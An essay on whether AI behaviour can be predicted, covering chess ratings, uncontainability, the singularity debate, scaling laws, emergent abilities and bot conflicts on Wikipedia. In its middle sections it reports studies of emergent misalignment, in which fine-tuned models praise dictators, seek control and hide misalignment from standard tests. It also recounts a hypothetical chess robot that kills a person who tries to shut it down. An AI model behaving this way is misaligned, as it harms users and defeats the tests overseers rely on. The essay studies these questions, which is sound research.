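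Chess ratings quantify how the result becomes more predictable as the gap in ability grows. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the standard formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>) per game, with a draw counting as half. The stronger player can expect 76 per cent of the points with a rating lead of 200, 91 per cent with a lead of 400 and 99 per cent with a lead of 800. This forecast requires only the two ratings, so someone can make it without knowing how the pieces move.

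When the gap in ability is small, the result is also hard to predict. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he played thirty-two chess computers at the same time in Hamburg in 1985 and beat them all, as most people would have predicted. He also beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. A year later an improved Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, a score that *Chess and Informatics* lists among the milestones of computer chess. Yampolskiy writes that all Deep Blue's developers could predict was that it would try to win, "and win it did". But they had good grounds to predict only that it would try. You can predict from a machine's goal what it will try to do, but to predict that it will succeed, you need evidence that it is good enough. Chess results were hardest to predict when people and machines were about equal, and today anyone can safely bet on the machine.

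In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, was so unusual that professional commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand. Although AlphaGo was the stronger player over the match, it also failed to predict a decisive move by Lee, his 78th in the fourth game, to which it had again given odds of about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo then played several poor moves and lost its only game of the match.

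### Knowing what the machine is trying to do

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that the drive to the airport wasn't strange, because a thermostat has the same property. If you set it to 20°C, you can't say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but you can say what the temperature will be. We can predict the result, but not the individual actions, of any system that keeps adjusting towards a known target and is able to reach it, so Yudkowsky's observation doesn't require a superior mind.

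A thermostat's target is on its dial and a chess program's is in the rules of chess, but a general AI system's goals have to be discovered. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum made this the central point of an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They agree that safety requires predicting only whether the results will fall within some acceptable set, such as outcomes in which humanity survives, since predicting every output would defeat the purpose of having the system. They deny that knowing the system's goals provides a shortcut, because finding out its goals is also a prediction problem.

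They give the example of a robot that engineers train to find a red square in a maze. It becomes very good at this, and the engineers conclude that it "wants" to reach the square. Outside the maze, it finds some red paint and starts painting the floor. It had learned to prefer red ground, which during training led to the same behaviour as wanting to reach the square.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider defining a system's goal as whatever it tends to bring about, and they call any prediction based on such a goal circular. That seems too strict. We know what our friends want largely from how they have behaved, and we use that knowledge to predict what they will do next. This is ordinary reasoning from past cases, and it is least reliable when the new situation differs greatly from the old ones, as with the paint. The difficulty is therefore limited evidence, which more varied tests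 can reduce.

They then argue that the problem may be insoluble. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If there were a fairly simple method of predicting whether a highly intelligent system's deliberation would lead to harm, the system could run the method on itself and learn the result in advance. That contradicts the assumption, so no such method exists.

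This argument is more interesting than Yampolskiy's proof because it would apply to predictors with computers as well as to unaided people. But it rules out only predictions made with certainty by methods simpler than the system itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle predict what they will choose for dinner, though this would take far more computation than the choice itself. Their assumption also fails for results that don't depend on the deliberation. A prisoner can spend all day deciding what to do and still know that he will be in his cell tonight. If a machine has no means of causing a particular harm, both its engineers and the machine can know that the harm won't happen, whatever the machine decides.

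### Options that nobody has thought of

The prisoner's prediction relies on the walls, and a locksmith might not share it. This raises a different worry, that a superior mind could have options nobody has considered. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, since the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

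The Arbital version of the article notes that an agent doesn't have to be more intelligent than us to be uncontainable. A program might surprise people by searching possibilities they find hard to explore, even if it is less competent than they are overall. This is another reason to doubt Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb, which estimates surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system it predicts.

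Yudkowsky also defines a strong form of uncontainability, in which people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. *Strong uncontainability*, a companion article, gives the example of someone from the tenth century trying to predict how a twentieth-century engineer would cool a house. They might think of diverting a stream through the living room, but not of an air conditioner. Even a complete blueprint wouldn't help them, because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity could drive a compressor. In such a case, checking a solution is no easier than finding one. A tenth-century inspector could not tell whether the blueprint would cool the house, or whether a slightly different one would electrocute the owner.

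How often this would happen with a superintelligence depends on how much we have left to discover. *Strong uncontainability* treats human psychology as a worrying case, because people have often found surprising ways to manipulate one another and nobody has a complete theory of how minds respond. Chemistry is more reassuring, since we know its rules precisely enough to be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The article also mentions the argument that people a thousand years ago had no idea how much they were missing, and that we may be no different. This argument has some force, but we understand some areas better than others, and an engineer can choose to rely on the ones we know best. For instance, restricting what a machine can say to people avoids some of the uncertainty about psychology.

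### Whether the future would be unknowable

Vinge extended the point about individual machines to history as a whole. In a 1993 essay, he argued that the creation of superhuman intelligence would be a "singularity" beyond which human forecasts would fail, and he compared it to "an opaque wall across the future". In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson records that he invited 34 people to comment, that thirteen did so, and that Vinge replied. Yampolskiy quotes two of the commenters, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, as critics of unpredictability.

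Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim, since it means that people can't find out what a post-singularity world would be like, not just that they don't know yet. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody could anticipate the effects of their actions. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he thought economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that the people who built the first superintelligence could influence its values, which would then shape everything it had the power to change, so knowing what its builders valued might be enough to predict roughly where the world was heading.

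The last prediction is the most useful but the least secure, because it assumes that the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom noted that a serious mistake could prevent this, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's robot shows what a small mistake might look like. Even if we knew the machine's values correctly, we might not be able to predict much about daily life, because it can be very hard to work out which arrangement of the world best satisfies a value.

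Nielsen began by asking what "unpredictable" means, and argued that a forecast only needs to treat some futures as more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was justified and useful to give Clinton a high probability of winning. Physics already rules out some futures. Faster-than-light signals, for example, would let people send messages into their own past, so a superintelligence very probably won't be able to use them. Physicists can also find new limits without new experiments. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Nielsen admitted that these limits were perhaps not the most interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economies.

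Hanson's own comment was about understanding rather than forecasting. Vinge had compared people's grasp of superhuman minds to a goldfish's grasp of people. Hanson replied that goldfish can't think abstractly, whereas human thought is general enough to understand a much more capable mind at least in outline. Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found Hanson's view more and more plausible. He was content to defend the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past.

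The physicist David Wolpert (2022) is less confident in human thought than Hanson. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, he infers from the limits of human language that human thinking is limited too. If he is right, some superhuman ideas may be beyond any explanation we could follow. That would count against Hanson's view, but much less against Nielsen's, because the limits Nielsen describes hold whether or not we understand the machine's reasons.

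### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability with Bayesian surprise, which is the amount by which an observation changes an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each possibility, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities after taking the observation into account. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

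surprise = Σ posterior × log<sub>2</sub>(posterior / prior)

The sum runs over all the possibilities, and the result is in bits. If nothing changes, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the surprise is 0. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) apply a similar idea to creative work, treating surprise as the change from the prior to the posterior assessment.

Suppose a tester thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. After a test, she puts the probability that it is safe at 0.9. The surprise is 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.5), or 0.763 − 0.232, which is about 0.53 bits. If the test had instead left her with a probability of 0.9 that the system was unsafe, the surprise would have been the same, because the two terms would have swapped places.

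Yudkowsky's two chess opponents give the same result. Suppose the weaker side gets a head start that makes each game even, and your opponent then makes a move you thought very unlikely. Your estimate of your chances might fall from 50 to 10 per cent against Kasparov, or rise from 50 to 90 per cent against the random player. Both moves carry 0.53 bits of surprise about who will win, although they change your chances in opposite directions.

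The measured unpredictability also depends on what is being predicted. An observer who already expects a champion to win may learn almost nothing from the result of a game, even if the played moves reveal a great deal about the champion's style. As the gap in ability between the players grows, the result should become less surprising, which is the opposite of what Yampolskiy's rule of thumb would suggest.

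The formula also cannot handle an option that the observer never considered. Such an option has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating beliefs, can never raise a probability from zero. The surprise is infinite when measured against the old list, and the observer has to add the option and start again. A tenth-century householder who had listed every way they knew to cool a house, and then felt an air conditioner working, would be in that position.

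## How well the behaviour of existing AI systems can be predicted

Researchers have spent years testing forecasts of how real AI systems behave, and their success depends on how much detail they try to predict. Developers can forecast a model's average performance quite accurately before training it, but they can forecast less reliably whether it will have a particular ability. Some changes in how models treat people have surprised researchers.

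### Scaling laws

A leading model costs too much to train twice, so developers test ideas on small models and use the results to estimate how a large one would perform. They usually predict the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 2 per cent, its loss on that token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and certainty gives 0. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text it did not see in training.

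A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use more computing, more data or a larger model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version:

L(C) = L<sub>∞</sub> + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

Here C is the amount of computing, and L<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. For example, several words would be equally reasonable after "My favourite colour is". Researchers estimate A, α and the floor from small training runs. If they subtract the floor and plot the remaining loss against C on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, which they can extend to larger runs.

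Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version with separate terms for the model's size and its data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with N weights and D training tokens, they found

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

The table applies this formula to three models. The last column shows the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean, e<sup>−loss</sup>).

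| Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 | 14.8% |

The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so each model needs about a hundred times as much as the one above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.45 and the second by only 0.22. According to the formula, no model of this kind would exceed 18.5 per cent.

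### How far the curves extend

A formula can fit past results well and still predict new ones badly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested an earlier formula on Hoffmann's original data. The formula matched the data well when they fitted it to all the runs. When they fitted it only to runs that used less computing, its predictions for the larger runs were noticeably worse. The largest of these used 50 times as much computing as any run in the fit. Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes between updates, worked at up to 1,000 times the computing, although their largest models had only about 2 billion weights.

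Small experiments can also mislead because small models are very sensitive to the settings researchers choose before each run, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found no reliable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but they found an accurate one when they tried 256. Even well-fitted curves diverged when extended far beyond the data, mainly because small runs give little information about where the floor is.

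Predictions from scaling laws can be wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their scaling laws that developers should increase the size of models much faster than the amount of data. According to Lourie and colleagues, this led developers to train several large models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues later tested Kaplan's law against their own. For one computing budget, the best model size was 4.68 billion weights according to Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion according to theirs. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one did better.

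Loss also matters less to users than whether the model can answer their questions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, directly from the computing used in training. They used twelve benchmarks and 130 experiments. When they extended their curves to models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by at most 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. OpenAI had earlier forecast GPT-4's average performance on programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing. It noted that larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems, even though the average improved smoothly.

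### The trend in benchmark scores

A scaling law describes models that one team builds in one way. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to follow progress across all developers. The record score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI fitted that line to record-setting models released up to June 2026 and extended it. For 12 November, the line gives a score of 168, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record. That is clearly above the trend but just inside the interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call the result "just one data point" in *The Epoch Brief*.

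Some of the gap may also come from the measurement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record with 169, but Lee had earlier given it 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That three-point revision is half the distance between Fable 5.2 and the trend line. The interval is almost ten points wide, which is about eight months of progress at the current rate.

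Before the steady line that began in 2024, the record rose by only about 6 points a year. That rate more than doubled after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Extending the older, slower line to November 2026 gives about 146, an error of 28 points, which is far larger than Fable 5.2's departure from the newer line.

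Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted later results. On three of them, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can reward correct answers automatically. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

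Trend lines work well as long as developers keep improving their models in much the same way. Nobody can use them to predict when a new method will arrive or how much it will help.

A single overall score also hides differences between abilities. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall than Claude Fable 5.1 but lower in software engineering, with 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Astra scored 170 in mathematics.

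### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If new abilities appear without warning as models grow, a smooth average won't help a developer who needs to know whether the next model can do something dangerous. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that this often happens. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it "by simply extrapolating" from the small ones (quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025). One of their examples was modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. Models seemed unable to do it until training reached about 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, after which their accuracy rose suddenly (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025).

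Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps could come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right independently with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the model's expected score is p<sup>10</sup>. Now suppose p improves smoothly, with each tenfold increase in computing replacing it with its square root.

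| Computing | Each token correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10× | 71% | 3% |
| 100× | 84% | 18% |
| 1,000× | 92% | 42% |
| 10,000× | 96% | 65% |
| 100,000× | 98% | 81% |

Accuracy per token improves most at the start, when the score for whole answers barely changes. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model has a 91 per cent chance of answering none correctly, so a researcher would probably conclude that it lacked the ability. The model two sizes up scores 18 per cent, and the ability seems to have appeared suddenly. A researcher who had measured accuracy per token, or used many more questions, would have anticipated the improvement.

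A jump in an all-or-nothing score can matter even when the underlying improvement is smooth. A bank transfer needs every digit of the account number to be right, and an attack on a computer may need every step to work. In such cases, the all-or-nothing score measures what people care about. Schaeffer's point is useful in practice because developers can sometimes forecast that score by tracking a smoother measure.

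Krajewski and colleagues had some success predicting a model's accuracy from the computing used to train it. Their formula says that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of computing, and the example in the table has exactly this form. The formula produces an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy rises slowly and then steeply, so the steep rise need not be a surprise. But they fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore forecast how fast an ability will improve once it has begun to show, which is less useful to someone worried about an ability that no model has yet.

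Other researchers have found jumps in ability that remain under better scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who plotted abilities against a model's loss rather than its size. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. The article discusses another explanation, that many supposedly new abilities are really the single ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

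If Du and colleagues are right, a jump in ability can be real and still be partly predictable. Developers can forecast a model's loss, so once they know the tipping point for an ability, they can estimate which future model will reach it. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal loss have about the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. But developers often change the data, and then equal loss no longer implies similar abilities. The same paper cites an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of benchmark tasks improve reliably with scale. On some of the others, models got worse as they grew, or got worse and then better.

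### Training that changes behaviour elsewhere

Developers also need to predict what a model will do with its abilities. Betley and colleagues reported a surprising result on this in 2025. They fine-tuned models that already behaved well, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 pieces of computer code with security flaws, written in response to requests that had not asked for flaws.

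Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. The models then wrote worse code, as one would have expected, but they also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned system is one that pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

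They also ran two controls. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the other control, they used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flaws alone were not enough either. The effect depended on whether the examples looked like the work of someone secretly harming the user.

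Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tests, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The rate in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) was 27.7 per cent. These experiments differ in their models and training data, so the rates are weak evidence of which kind of data is worse.

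One of several proposed explanations is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples brings out a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides the most direct evidence for this. The researchers found a pattern in the numbers passed between the network's layers that four unrelated kinds of harmful training had in common. The pattern was present before any fine-tuning. Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had never had the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

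That experiment supports the idea of a malicious character but doesn't explain why training brings it out, when the model could learn only to write flawed code. Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad change is easier to learn than a narrow rule that applies only to code, and that it fits the examples better and is more stable. Minegishi and colleagues instead point out that a network stores many features in overlapping sets of numbers, so strengthening one feature can strengthen others by accident. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data, so it is impossible to say which is best.

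The kind of misalignment also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on wrong advice tend to give harmful recommendations. A developer who knows that some training data is bad can now predict that the damage may spread to other behaviour, but not exactly what form it will take.

Critics object that no developer would train a model only on insecure code, and that a realistic mixture would contain plenty of harmless examples, which is a fair reason not to treat the rates as forecasts for commercial models. But developers do sometimes unknowingly reward a model for cheating, and customers fine-tune models on their own narrow data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* studies a case of such fine-tuning, in which someone trains a model to take one political position and it adopts a much broader ideology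 as a side effect.

### Predicting success on a single task

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) sets out a research programme whose goal is prediction itself. Zhou and colleagues want to predict whether a system's output will be valid, which can mean correct, safe or whatever else matters to the user. Like Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they don't try to predict the exact output.

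In one illustration, six self-driving systems all succeed on 62.5 per cent of journeys, but their failures are not equally predictable. One system's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. Two others show no obvious pattern. Passengers can use the first system safely by staying off winding roads, but they have no such way to avoid the failures of the last two.

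To measure the difference, Zhou and colleagues ask how well the best available forecaster could do. One way to score a forecast is to take the probability it gave to success, subtract 1 if the system succeeded or 0 if it failed, and square the result. A system's unpredictability is the lowest average score that any forecaster in a chosen group can achieve.

Suppose, to simplify their example, that one car always succeeds on straight roads and always fails on winding ones. A forecaster who can see the road scores 0, while one who knows only the average success rate predicts a 62.5 per cent chance of success every time and scores 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. The car is the same in both cases, so this measure depends on the observer, as does the definition used for premise 2.

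Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance. They propose balancing the two, however, because they recognise that a useless system can be predictable, as a car that fails on every journey would be. The right balance depends on how much harm a failure does. If passengers who decide not to travel lose only the journey, a car that accepts every journey and fails at random on one in a thousand is better than the car that fails only on winding roads, unless the harm from a failure exceeds about 374 times the value of a journey. A failure by a pizza delivery robot probably does less harm than that, but a crash with people in the car does far more, so passengers should prefer the car that works less often but fails predictably.

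The programme's main tool is an assessor, a separate model that learns from past test results to predict whether a given system will succeed at a given task. Researchers built a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks to provide these results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that each question has ratings on 18 scales, including the knowledge it requires and how unusual it is. Researchers run a system on these questions, learn how its success depends on the ratings, and predict its success on a new question from that question's ratings.

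*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) extends this approach to jobs by comparing what a system is good at with what a task requires. This comparison is needed because people's intuitions are a poor guide. A person who can solve hard mathematical problems can nearly always count the items in a list, but an AI system that can solve such problems may still miscount.

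An assessor can learn only from the tests it was trained on. *Beyond the high score* (2025) warns that choosing different test tasks would have produced different estimates of a system's abilities. This is especially a problem for rare and serious harms, because the test results may include no examples of them.

### What developers can and cannot foresee

Before training a new model, a developer can use smaller models to forecast its loss and many of its average scores to within a few points, provided that the models have similar data and design. These forecasts are unreliable for abilities that none of the smaller models has begun to show, and for the side effects of a new kind of training.

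After training, the developer can test the model directly, which removes much of the uncertainty, but good test results may not carry over to real use. Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two averaged 65 per cent. One reason it gives for the gap between benchmark results and real work is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model in that round met the standard expected of an employee.

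Tests of behaviour can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers added an instruction that made the conversation resemble the original coding examples, a substantial share of the model's answers to two of the eight questions were misaligned again.

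A model can pass every test and still fail on rare occasions. If it passes 10,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would still allow up to 300 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the way people will use the model. To meet that assumption for the repaired GPT-4o, a tester would have had to think of asking ordinary questions in a conversation that looked like programming.

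## Why unpredictability alone does not establish danger

Nobody can fully predict today's AI systems, and their rare failures and the side effects of new kinds of training are especially hard to foresee. According to premise 3, this makes the systems potentially threatening to people. But many unpredictable things are harmless, and some of the deadliest things are easy to predict.

### Lotteries, chess programs and landmines

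A lottery that draws six balls from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results. Nobody can predict which will come up, but the draw itself is harmless. Lotteries can harm people who spend too much on tickets, but that harm comes from the operator predictably paying out less than it takes in.

A strong chess program's individual moves are hard to predict, even when it is predictably going to win. As long as the program can only move pieces on a board, the worst outcome is that its opponent loses the game.

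A landmine is predictable and deadly. Anyone who knows how it works can say what will happen when a person steps on it. Mines kill people partly because the victims don't know where they are. A map and a fence would save lives by keeping people away from the mines, which would be as deadly as before.

Making a mine less predictable can make it less dangerous. Suppose that new mines always explode when someone steps on them, but that damp has got into some old ones, which now explode only 50 per cent of the time. Predictions about whether a damp mine will explode can be right only about half the time, but a person who steps on one is half as likely to set it off as a person who steps on a new one.

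### Wikipedia's quarrelling bots

Software can surprise people for years without doing much harm. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied bots that do chores on Wikipedia, such as correcting links. They counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, across thirteen language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with an average of 3 among human editors. Bots also make far more edits than people do, so this doesn't mean that they were more prone to conflict. But some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years, although their owners had built all of them to improve the encyclopaedia.

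Tsvetkova and colleagues attributed this to a lack of coordination between the owners. The conflict wasted effort and kept some articles from progressing. The researchers believed it had ended by the time they published, because most of it had come from links between languages, which a central database took over in 2013.

Yasseri (2017), a member of the team, drew a more alarming conclusion in *Never mind killer robots*. He argued that systems of bots become less predictable as they grow and as each bot gains autonomy. He then imagined self-driving cars from different countries meeting at a junction, which could become "lethally risky" if they followed different conventions, and finally a whole system of armed robots. The Wikipedia study gives some support to his claim about unpredictability, but none to the inference that unpredictability is deadly. Conflicting conventions can kill someone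 when two cars meet because cars are heavy and fast, but between two Wikipedia bots they leave a link in the wrong format.

The bots' behaviour may also have been less surprising than it looked. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis for seven language editions in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years, so they knew what the bots were for. They found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles, and in 94 per cent of cases the reverted bot never reverted the other bot in return.

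Most of these reverts were routine maintenance. In 2009, for example, a human editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to the article. Seven months later, another person removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. The edit log shows one bot undoing another's work, but both were running the same code to update redirects after people changed the title. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4 per cent of the reverts, and probably about 0.5 per cent, were real conflicts.

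The real conflicts did surprise the bots' owners. Mathbot wrote certain links in a long form that FrescoBot shortened, and the two reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016 a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of the references it was meant to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the pair made 396 reverts on fifteen pages before CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

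The damage was small because the bots could only edit pages, anyone could undo their edits, and any administrator could block them. Those limits would have worked equally well if the bots had been far less predictable.

### Autonomy without a will

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) blame much of the fear of AI on the word "autonomous". Autonomy in people means the capacity to choose freely, but a program is autonomous only in the sense that it determines its actions while running, based on the conditions it encounters and without human intervention.

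One of their examples is a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on fixed criteria. If two companies tie, the program could choose between them with a half-mirror, which randomly sends each particle of light one of two ways. Nobody can predict which way a particle will go, so the choice is as unpredictable as anything can be. But it only determines which of two equally rated companies the program buys shares in.

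*AI Anxiety*, a second article by Johnson and Verdicchio, describes how the confusion turns into fear. The word "autonomy" suggests something with "free will and interests of its own", and people then expect the machine to serve those interests in ways they can't foresee. This reasoning makes some sense for people. If a colleague starts behaving unpredictably, we may suspect him of hidden motives. The share-buying program, however, is unpredictable only because it uses a half-mirror.

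They also point out that a machine's parts and programming limit how it can surprise us. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can't predict its path across the floor but can be sure that it won't fly. Microsoft had to shut down a Twitter chatbot that had learned racial slurs from users, but its unexpected behavior was limited to what it tweeted and did not extend to other activities, such as using internet banking.

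Johnson and Verdicchio discuss a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills a person who tries to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. They ask, "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" The robot would need an arm that could hold a knife, sensors to find the victim and software to control the attack, none of which it needs for chess. Someone would have had to supply these, or at least the means of acquiring them. Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for leaving out the people who design, connect, deploy and maintain a system.

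*AI Anxiety* accepts that bad decisions by people can produce AI systems that are unpredictable, dangerous and out of control, and that switching such a system off will be more disruptive as people come to depend on it. It argues that we should worry about the people who make those decisions.

The argument about free will refutes anyone who infers hostility from unpredictability. But a machine can be dangerous without hostility, as a landmine is. Many writers who fear advanced AI make the same point. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) attributes the risk to indifference rather than malevolence, and compares it to people destroying an anthill while building a motorway. The argument about people is also correct, but it establishes only who is responsible for a danger, as people are for the landmines they lay, and not how large the danger is.

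### The reply from hindsight

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply to Johnson and Verdicchio's treatment of an imagined accident involving AIBO, a robot dog. In the example, which comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, the dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Matthias thought nobody could have foreseen this, so nobody was responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio answered that designers who gave the dog the ability to gallop and the goal of saving power should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles.

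Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy find the words "should have" alarming because people say them after the accident. They argue that most researchers can't foresee all such risks, so designers need help from people who specialise in looking for them. This is their best point, because saying that a designer is responsible for the dog's behaviour does not help the designer predict it.

The survey also argues that both people and machines can be dangerous, and that people may be less predictable than current programs, which is a reason to check people's designs more carefully. Johnson and Verdicchio could accept all of this. Finally, the survey notes that someone could use a completely predictable AI system with no autonomy to do deliberate harm. That is true, but it gives premise 3 little support, because it puts such a system in the same class as the landmine and means that making AI predictable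 would not be enough to make it safe.

### What agents have changed

One part of Johnson and Verdicchio's case has become weaker since 2017. They wrote that anyone who read the Roomba's software and found no instruction to calculate the square root of 2 could predict that it would never do so. This reasoning doesn't work for an agent with a command line, because the agent can write and run such an instruction even if its developers never wrote one.

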